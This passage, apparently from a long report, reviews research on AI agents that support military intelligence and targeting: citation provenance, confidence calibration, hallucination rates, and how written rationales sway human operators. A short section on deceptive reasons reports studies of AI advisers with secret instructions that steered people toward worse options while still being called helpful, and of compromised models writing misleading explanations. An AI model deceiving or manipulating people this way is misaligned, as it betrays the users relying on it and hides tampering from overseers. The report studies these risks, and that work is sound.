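Intelligence agencies now circulate such products. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts its fully automatic products in a template labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The template also shows whether a machine analyzed the image or only distributed the result. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without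 humans* (2026) adds that Ellis expects AI coworkers in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

One such product nearly caused serious harm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began making plans in response. An agent that found this report in an archive could have cited it accurately even though the claim was false.

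Labels help if they stay with the text, but a template around the edge of a page may disappear when software splits the page into passages for searching. A December 2024 ODNI standard covers how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and AI services when they use public or commercial information, according to Federal News Network. It also calls on agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

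In the Brazilian system, a small vision model writes descriptions of the diagrams in manuals, and the software stores these with the surrounding text. An answer that cites a page about a radar may therefore depend on the model's description of a drawing, and this can be hard to notice. Opening the citation is worthwhile because the analyst can then look at the drawing itself.

### Evidence the operator doesn't see

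The original intercept may be classified above the analyst's clearance. Directive 206 lets writers leave details out of an endnote for this reason, if enough remains for someone with access to find the source. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) provides for "tearlines", versions of a report at the lowest classification that still protects its sources and methods. With only an endnote or a tearline, the analyst may be able to confirm that a source exists, but a colleague with the right clearance would have to check whether it supports the agent's sentence.

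Whoever configures the agent has to choose how much it may read. If it can read only what the operator can, the operator can check every citation, but the agent may miss, for example, the one report that identifies a building as a clinic. If it can read more, it may find that report but cite something the operator can't open, or disclose its contents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests limiting agents' access by need to know and by the kind of work they support. It also proposes measuring the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence. The architecture is a concept without a prototype. The measure would be more useful if it counted only chains that the operator has permission to follow.

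Operators can also miss evidence that the agent found but did not cite. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, calls for analysis informed by all relevant information available. The warehouse agent's searches returned eleven passages, and its rationale cites three. If one of the other eight were a recent business record showing that a food wholesaler rents the building, leaving it out would not change precision or recall, because both measures start from the sentences the agent wrote.

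An analyst with the log can read the eight uncited passages in a few minutes and find the wholesaler. Evidence the search tool discarded is harder to recover. In the Brazilian design, at least 15 of the 20 passages from the first search never reach the model. The best precaution is to search the archive separately for signs that the building is civilian, using search terms the agent did not use.

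### Whether people open the sources

Citations protect against errors only if someone reads the cited documents. The tests of citation accuracy above can't show how often people read them, because software fetched or altered the sources in those tests. An analyst proposing a target has good reason to check but may have very little time.

The Brazilian pilot compared four analysts with the assistant on a ten-question test. The assistant matched their score of eight and took 7 minutes, compared with their average of 26.5. The analysts worked only from the manual, so the pilot didn't test whether they would open the assistant's citations or ignore them. Dantas and colleagues plan an experiment in which analysts will use the assistant.

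That experiment could measure the habit with almost no extra work, because software that displays a citation can also record each click. Armed forces that already use such assistants could do the same. They most need to know the share of accepted recommendations for which nobody opened a source.

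## What a model's statement of confidence is worth

An analyst with no time to open three documents can still read "high confidence" next to the warehouse. If such statements were accurate, the analyst could use them to tell which recommendations most need checking. Their accuracy depends partly on how the system produces them.

### Where the figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model, which generates "high confidence" or "90%" like any other text.

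Software can instead use the probabilities that the model computes for those words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) did this with multiple-choice questions. If the model gave the letter C a probability of 46%, the researchers took 46% as its confidence in that answer. A sentence about a warehouse has no answer letter, and its probability depends on its wording as well as its content. For questions with short written answers, the researchers therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

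A developer can also run the agent 20 times and count how often it gives the same answer. If 17 runs propose the warehouse, the figure is 85%. This measures consistency, which proves little about whether the answer is right if every run finds the same three-year-old imagery report.

The remaining method is to train a separate program on an agent's past runs with known outcomes, so that it can recognize failed runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), by Salesforce's AI research group, describes one that uses features of the whole run, not just the final answer. It beat strong alternatives on eight benchmarks. A targeting cell would have trouble training such a program because it seldom learns for certain which of its recommendations were right.

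Steyvers and colleagues note that users don't normally see a model's internal probabilities and have to judge from its language. So an operator should assume that a confidence phrase is the model's own wording unless the vendor documents another method. Earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite found such wording less accurate than the internal probabilities.

### Calibration and the Brier score

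Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the agent marks 50 recommendations as 90% confident, and ground troops later find that 35 were right. The agent was right 70% of the time, so its stated confidence was 20 points too high.

The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened, case by case. For each recommendation, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the recommendation was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better:

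(35 × (0.9 − 1)² + 15 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 50 = (0.35 + 12.15) / 50 = 0.25

The table compares this with other statements the agent could have made about the same 50 recommendations.

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 50 | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 50% for all 50 | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 50 | None | 0.21 |
| 90% for 30 (27 right), 40% for 20 (8 right) | None | 0.15 |

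By this score, the 90% labels were no better than marking every recommendation 50%. Marking each one 70% would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped the analyst decide which buildings to check. The last row is equally well calibrated and far more useful, because 12 of the 15 errors are among the 20 recommendations marked 40%. An operator therefore needs confidence figures that are correct on average and also differ between right and wrong recommendations.

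### How well recent models do

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to state the probability that each of their answers was correct. On average, the models stated 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them.

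To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models also stated the probability that their guess was correct to within a certain number of years. Official life tables give the correct probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, while the correct figure was 9.6%.

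Models trained to reason before answering did much better on this task. Over all levels of difficulty, their stated confidence was 53.5% against a true figure of 54.2%, while that of the other models was 66.5% against 52.8%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have improved further. But the models may have learned published life expectancy statistics in training, and nobody publishes statistics on how often a building with earth banks and trucks contains ammunition.

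### Guessing instead of declining to answer

A model that lacks the information to answer a question can say so, and some models do this much more often than others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test includes what the firm calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers 3,000 questions once, without tools such as web search.

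| Model | Reasoning effort | Rate | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October 28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October 28 |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

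The rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and got 11% of the remaining 42% wrong, so its wrong answers came to about 5% of all questions. For Argon the share was about 2%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Argon was cautious, but it was not the most knowledgeable model, since it answered ten percentage points fewer questions correctly than Carbon.

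How often a model guesses when it lacks the answer can change a lot from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, on a slightly revised set of questions. A headquarters whose vendor had updated GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would have received a model that answered more questions correctly but guessed more often when it lacked the answer.

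Vendors' own figures also need careful reading. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Both are so far from 51% that OpenAI must have been using "hallucination rate" to mean something different.

The warehouse agent has a search tool, so these rates don't predict how often it will be wrong. But they are relevant when a search finds nothing useful, because a model that tends to guess may then write something plausible instead of reporting that the archive has no recent photograph. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing to tests that reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones. A defense ministry would make the same mistake if it chose its agent by counting only correctly identified targets.

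### Unfamiliar places and deceptive enemies

Calibration is an average over the cases in a test, and a good average can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent gives 80% confidence for each of 100 buildings and is correct on 80 of them. Eighty of the 100 buildings are in a region where the armed forces have operated for years, and the agent is correct on 72 of those, or 90%. The other 20 are in a city it has little information about, and it is correct on eight of those, or 40%. If the war moves to that city, the agent may continue to give 80% confidence and be wrong more often than right.

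Michael and colleagues' results make this more likely. In their tests, confidence fell less than accuracy as questions became harder. An unfamiliar theater of war makes most questions harder because the buildings look different, there are fewer reports, and another army may set up its depots differently.

A new record takes time to build. An agent that was really right 90% of the time would get three or more of its first ten recommendations wrong about 7% of the time. After three errors in ten cases, a commander would have good reason to doubt the 90% label but could not be sure it was false.

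A deceptive enemy is a harder problem, because the enemy chooses some of the cases the agent sees. Troops who learn what the agent looks for can pile earth banks around an empty shed and park trucks beside it for a week. If the agent's confidence rises with each sign, the decoy may get a higher figure than any real store, while ammunition in an ordinary garage gets a low one. Running the agent 20 times wouldn't help, because every run would use the same planted evidence. There seems to be no public test of models' calibration against an opponent trying to mislead them. The best precaution is to look for evidence the agent did not use and that is hard to fake.

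### Many fairly certain steps

An agent's recommendation depends on a series of steps, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. If ten steps must all be right and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 95% overall, each step would need a chance of about 99.5%.

The errors in the ten steps may not be independent. If they tend to occur together, for instance because one wrong map grid spoils every step, the chance that all ten steps are correct can be as high as 95%. If they never occur together, it falls to 50%. An operator who saw ten steps at 95% each on a screen could not tell which figure applied.

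This multiplication suits a convoy plan, in which one wrong bridge limit ruins the route. It suits the warehouse example less well, because the trucks and the intercept both suggest an ammunition store, and the building could still be one if either sign were wrong. An agent can also correct an early mistake later in its run.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that at each step an agent should give the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It is often unclear whether a single step was correct, because many different steps can lead to a good result, but the outcome is usually clear. In the paper's experiment, the software recorded 50% whenever the model failed to write a readable number. An operator who saw that figure would take it for even odds, so the screen should show that the estimate is missing.

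Agents are not yet good at judging their chance of success on a whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate this chance before, during and after tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. This is surprising because the reviewer has more information. Models, like people, may find finished work persuasive. Telling the model to look for faults produced the best-calibrated estimates, and a vendor could easily do this before putting "high confidence" on the screen.

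### Fixed words for probability

American intelligence agencies have long had trouble with phrases about likelihood that readers interpret differently. Their directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, deals with this by assigning a range of probabilities to each phrase.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
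| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes these likelihoods from an analyst's confidence, which depends on sources and reasoning. An analyst with excellent sources could have high confidence that a building has a roughly even chance of holding ammunition. To prevent confusion, the directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The agent's "high confidence" could refer to either.

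Language models learned these phrases from writers of all kinds, few of whom followed the directive. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave some probability phrases numbers similar to those people give, but differed from people on others. Models also change their wording when instructed to. Steyvers and colleagues told models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and got all three versions for the same answer to a physics question.

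A vendor could therefore include the directive's table in the agent's instructions and get output that looks like a proper intelligence assessment. To find out whether the agent's words meant what they mean in the table, someone would have to collect the recommendations marked "very likely" and check whether between 80% and 95% of them were right.

### How people read confidence

In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read a model's answers with its ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

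Readers were also poor at telling which answers were right. The researchers measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, and the readers' estimates scored 59% to 60%. The models' probabilities thus contained useful information about likely errors, but most of it did not reach the readers.

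A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers believed answers less when the text began with "I am not sure". They believed longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were more accurate in both respects. However, the researchers selected these cases from existing data and did not test readers on a system with matched wording.

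Most people in these experiments lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. An intelligence officer would know more about ammunition stores and might be harder to impress. But the result fits the warehouse rationale, whose four smooth sentences would read the same whether the model's internal probability was 55% or 95%. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that a language model can vary how persuasively it writes independently of how confident it is.

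Good estimates of an AI's uncertainty can improve people's decisions. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 445 people made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a display of its uncertainty. The prediction alone improved accuracy a lot, and adding the uncertainty display improved it slightly more (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). A second experiment with 600 people found no clear difference between needle and dot displays, or between showing a single value and a range.

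The gain would probably be smaller in a headquarters. The researchers used the correct answers to make sure that the uncertainty figures were good, which nobody can do with a live target. Their AI was a conventional statistical model, not a language model, and they recruited the participants through a website, although other researchers have tried confidence labels on military cadets. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could judge how reliable the figures were. The analyst looking at the warehouse gets no such feedback unless someone keeps a record of earlier recommendations and displays it beside the new one, showing, for example, that 35 of the last 50 recommendations marked 90% were right.

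## How written explanations change people's decisions

An operator could tolerate a flawed rationale if reading it led to better decisions. Researchers test whether reasons improve decisions by giving some people only a machine's recommendation and others the same recommendation with reasons. In most of these experiments, the reasons made people follow the machine more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. The exceptions mostly involve one kind of task.

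This pattern predates language-model agents. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reported that explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the AI was wrong. According to Marusich and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations built from rules or lists of important factors often improved decisions no more than the recommendation alone. Those explanations were often hard to read, so there was some hope that language models, which write their reasons in ordinary prose, would do better.

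### The Army Research Laboratory experiment

Marusich and colleagues, from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, tested that hope on 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, and the other half whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 69% of the time for the students and 72% to 76% for the adults.

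One group saw nothing else. A second also read a neutral rationale by GPT-4o, and a third read one that the researchers had told the model to write in a persuasive style. The fourth group read one that the researchers had told the model to write using propaganda and logical fallacies. One of these texts called any doubt about a student "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential". Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

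Neither accuracy (p = 0.44) nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy differed significantly between the groups. But people followed the prediction more often with a neutral rationale than without one (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive rationale had a similar but weaker effect that was not statistically significant, and the propaganda seems to have put some readers off.

The researchers then did an unplanned analysis of where the extra reliance came from. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding a rationale increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people seem to have become worse at telling the two apart.

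This doesn't rule out a small gain in accuracy. Suppose a rationale makes people follow both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, and the model is right 70% of the time. Accuracy then rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or two points. With about 1,600 decisions per group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. But such a gain would come from following a fairly good model more blindly, and a headquarters could get it by telling operators to accept every prediction.

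Fewer people did better than the AI when the rationale was persuasive, but the difference was not significant. The share was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with a neutral rationale, and 23% to 24% with the two persuasive ones. The propaganda also slowed people down. The measured times leave out much of the reading, because the text appeared word by word and timing began only when it was complete. At the average speed the researchers set, a 200-word rationale would have taken about 12 seconds to appear.

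The participants were civilians without specialist knowledge of the subject, and no lives depended on their answers. They also got immediate feedback, which an analyst proposing targets rarely gets. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write rationales from the same instructions. The texts differed in broadly the same ways, so the researchers don't expect newer models to change the results much. Participants could not question the model. Doing so might have helped them or persuaded them further.

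Rationales could also be more useful in a headquarters than in this study. The table already contained every fact about the student, so the rationale could add only interpretation. The warehouse rationale includes facts about trucks and an intercept that the analyst may not have known. Those facts could help someone who would otherwise see only a marker on a map, although a list of the three sources would provide them too.

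### Screening proposals for a competition

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social projects. Some entries came with no AI advice, some with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and some with the recommendation and a rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions.

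Screeners who received AI advice, with or without a written rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners who received none. The rationale made no difference when the model recommended a pass or a failure on objective criteria, which a screener could settle from facts. When the model recommended failure on a matter of opinion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale.

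A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It found that recommendations improved screening with or without a rationale, and that adding a rationale made screeners more likely to follow the advice but didn't make their decisions better. In the newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. They also made screeners less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong, in the paper's words by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

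The rationale's overall effect was not large. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the same version, reports that screeners agreed with the model roughly 75% of the time whether or not the advice included a rationale, compared with 54% for screeners who saw no advice. Most of the influence therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale's additional effect was mainly in rejections.

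Four experts' opinions served as the standard of correctness, since nobody yet knows which health projects will succeed. If the model identified real weaknesses that the panel missed, some of the rejections counted as wrong were right. The bias toward rejection also may not carry over to targeting. Rejecting a proposal is like leaving a warehouse off a target list, because both leave things as they are, but the agent in the example recommends adding the warehouse. An agent that recommends ruling a building out would be a closer parallel.

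The effects were the same for the 72 screeners classed as experts and the 156 others. But "expert" here meant an MIT Solve employee, sponsor or reviewer, so the comparison is weak evidence about people with years of training in the subject they are judging, such as military officers.

More encouragingly, screeners who clicked the mouse more while considering a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. The rationale may have given careful screeners something specific to check, or screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more while looking for support.

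### Trust in simulated triage

A pilot study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested decisions closer to those made in war. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) had 263 civilians without medical training choose which casualty to treat first in written scenarios. Participants then saw what an artificial decision-maker had chosen in a similar scenario and rated how much they trusted it. Some saw its explanation, some had to press a button to see it, and some got no explanation.

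Agreement had the largest effect on trust. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant (p = 0.02). Leaving out the explanation lowered the odds by about a third, but this could be chance (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues' regression doesn't support their claim that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI. The relevant terms are far from significant, and the estimated effect was smaller among people who agreed, for whom leaving out the explanation lowered the odds by only about 10%.

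The pilot measured trust, not accuracy, and its scenarios deliberately had no right answer, so it can't show whether explanations help people decide well. It does suggest that an analyst who already suspects the warehouse will tend to trust an agent that also calls it suspicious, whether or not the agent gives a four-sentence explanation.

### Why a rationale persuades

People judge an account partly by how well it fits the facts they know. In an experiment, Barron and Fries (*Narrative Persuasion*, 2024) found that this fit largely determines how persuasive a story is, and that people trying to persuade others tailor their stories to fit those facts. A language model easily fits its reasons to the facts of a case, because those facts are in the text it is given.

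A reason can fit the facts and still not help a reader tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose that trucks stop at night at nine out of ten ammunition stores near the front, and at eight out of ten ordinary warehouses there. An analyst thinks a building is equally likely to be either, then learns that trucks stop there at night. The analyst should now put the probability that it is an ammunition store at 53%. "Military trucks have stopped there on four of the past six nights" sounds like much stronger evidence, because the reader imagines an ammunition store and the trucks fit. To judge the evidence properly, the reader would also have to consider how often trucks stop at ordinary warehouses, and nothing in the rationale prompts them to.

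The sample rationales that Marusich and colleagues published show how flexible such reasons are. GPT-4o predicted that a student whose parents had both finished only high school would pass. The mildly persuasive version presented the parents' schooling as an obstacle the student was overcoming, while the propaganda version presented it as a sign of a family that values education. For an executive who worked just 28 hours a week, the rationale for predicting a high income was that the short week might indicate a high hourly wage. A reader can accept each of these reasons, and would probably have accepted the opposite ones if the model had predicted failure or a low income.

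A staff officer usually needs some knowledge and effort to write a clear, well-organized assessment, so readers reasonably treat clear writing as a sign of careful work. A language model writes clear prose as easily for a bad recommendation as for a good one, so its fluency can mislead them. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers believed longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. They may have been treating the writing as a sign of careful work in the same way.

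Reading a neat explanation also makes people feel that they understand. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Someone who feels the matter is clear has less reason to open the imagery report.

Checking an AI's answer also takes effort. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) attributes overreliance to the mental shortcuts people use for most decisions. By another account, people choose more deliberately to save effort. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos discusses an experiment where people could check an AI's answer about a passage either by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and most people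 just accepted the answer. By this account, people will use an explanation if it makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch.

An analyst can also mistake an agent's reasons for independent confirmation. If the analyst has already read the old imagery report, and the agent then recommends the warehouse because of the same report, the analyst has learned almost nothing new. Nour ITS (2026) reports in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* that MIT researchers found this mistake made joint decisions worse.

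An analyst may instead know something the agent doesn't, for example that a food wholesaler moved into the building last month. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's reasoning trusted it too much and made less use of knowledge that only they had. This may be the most worrying of these findings for military operators, because such knowledge is one of the main reasons to have a person decide.

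The objections that explanations provoke aren't necessarily good ones. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation drew attention to gender than when it drew attention to task-relevant factors. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

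### Experts who repeat the agent's reasons

Most participants in these experiments were not specialists in the task, but *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) studied 50 people who work with causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each participant analyzed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, two choices were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for.

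The experts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The experiment also had no group that saw the agent's choice without its arguments. The result still matters for commanders, who often judge a recommendation by how well a subordinate can defend it. An analyst could fluently defend choosing the warehouse using only the agent's reasons, and the commander would hear what sounded like an independent human judgment.

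### Deceptive reasons

The rationales in the Army experiment supported the prediction the model had made. A compromised model could instead write reasons meant to mislead. Danry and colleagues found in 2025 that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This makes some sense, because a deceptive writer can invent whatever evidence fits best instead of relying on the evidence that exists.

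People may not notice when an AI adviser steers them toward a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option by a factor of five to eight, yet between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. A headquarters that monitored its AI agent through user satisfaction could therefore fail to notice that an enemy had tampered with the model.

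### Disclaimers and highlighted words

If rationales make people too willing to accept advice, a designer might add a warning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested warnings on 400 people in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong.

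One group saw the model's advice alone. A second saw it with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, and a third saw it with highlighting on the words where the model's output was uncertain. A fourth group saw advice that did not state the model's answer directly, so they had to work it out themselves.

The additions made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally less on right advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people rely on the model more appropriately, and only on the logic questions. Leaving out the direct answer made people better at sticking with their own correct judgment, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after choosing correctly.

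Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it least, probably because it marks uncertainty about words, which readers can easily mistake for uncertainty about facts. A model might give "surrounded" and "ringed" similar probabilities in its sentence about the earth banks, but give "ammunition" a probability close to 1. The highlighting would then draw the analyst's attention to the wrong word.

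The disclaimer's effect also might not last. Participants saw it on four questions, but an operator would see the same line on every recommendation for months and would probably stop reading it.

### Tasks in which explanations helped

Some studies have found clear benefits. Martens and colleagues (2025) had a language model write stories from the output of SHAP, which calculates how much each factor contributed to a conventional model's prediction. According to Marusich and colleagues, people who read the stories understood that model's reasoning far better than people who saw the raw numbers, but the stories didn't affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

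These stories differ from an agent's rationale because the language model only put into words another program's calculation of which factors mattered. The warehouse agent has no such calculation to report. The study also compared the stories with raw SHAP output, which most people find hard to read, so it mainly shows that prose is clearer than a chart of numbers.

The best evidence that a rationale can improve decisions comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested explanations on visual puzzles, where people choose the missing piece of a pattern, and on law school logic questions. In both experiments, the researchers selected the items so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The table gives the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted, the share of its wrong answers that they replaced with the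 correct one, and their overall accuracy.

| Task and form of help | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer with rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, answer with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
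| Logic, answer with rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, the model's rationale helped people accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. They were the only group in the logic experiment that was more accurate than the AI, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

The rationale had no such benefit on the puzzles. In a separate experiment, 27 people solved puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they read or saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

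The 16.2% figure does not prove that rationales hide errors. The differences in correcting wrong answers on the puzzles were not quite significant (p = 0.055). Each group had only 20 people, and the rationales and probabilities came from different AI models, which may have made different kinds of mistakes. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the first version of the paper had "The Persuasion Paradox" in its title and that the August revision dropped the idea.

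Smaller studies are consistent with the logic result. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers rated how far parties in a network deserved trust, and their accuracy was 29% higher with a language model's step-by-step explanations. Some of that gain may have come just from learning the model's answer. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), 68 people checked factual claims. Correct rationales raised their trust, which suggests that they noticed some of the incorrect ones, but expressions of certainty also raised their trust.

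Unlike the other tasks, the logic questions give the reader everything needed to check the argument. Each question is a short text with one correct answer, and each step of the rationale either follows from the text or doesn't. Following someone else's argument is easier than finding one, so the rationale reduces the effort of checking, as Vasconcelos's account requires. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to go back to the picture to see whether a sentence about shapes is true, which is nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. Checking can't settle whether a student will pass, because the facts in the table don't determine the outcome.

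People who have the material sometimes still follow wrong advice. Many participants did so in a study by Bo and colleagues, which used logic questions from the same test.

Planning the supply convoy is the agent's task that most resembles a logic question. If the agent writes that a 20-ton truck can cross a bridge with a 25-ton limit, then sends a 30-ton truck over it in the next line, a logistics officer with the route and limits on screen can find the mistake. Assessing the warehouse is more like the student example, because the four sentences describe signs that an ammunition store and an ordinary building can share. An analyst can agree with every sentence and still not know what is inside.

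## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Almost everyone in the experiments on written explanations was a civilian. Military operators have different training and may have to answer for people's deaths, so they could rely on a machine either more or less than civilians do. They can show automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's advice, or algorithm aversion, which means rejecting the advice when it is right or preferring the same advice from a person.

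Lawyers and ethicists who write about military AI mostly worry about automation bias. Until recently, few researchers had tested for it with military participants. Experiments at West Point, in Australia and in Israel have found less automation bias than those writers expect, but the results depend heavily on how each experiment measured it.

### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. Participants used wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice pictures they got ten more, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. The last five were harder because one of the three features could be completely hidden.

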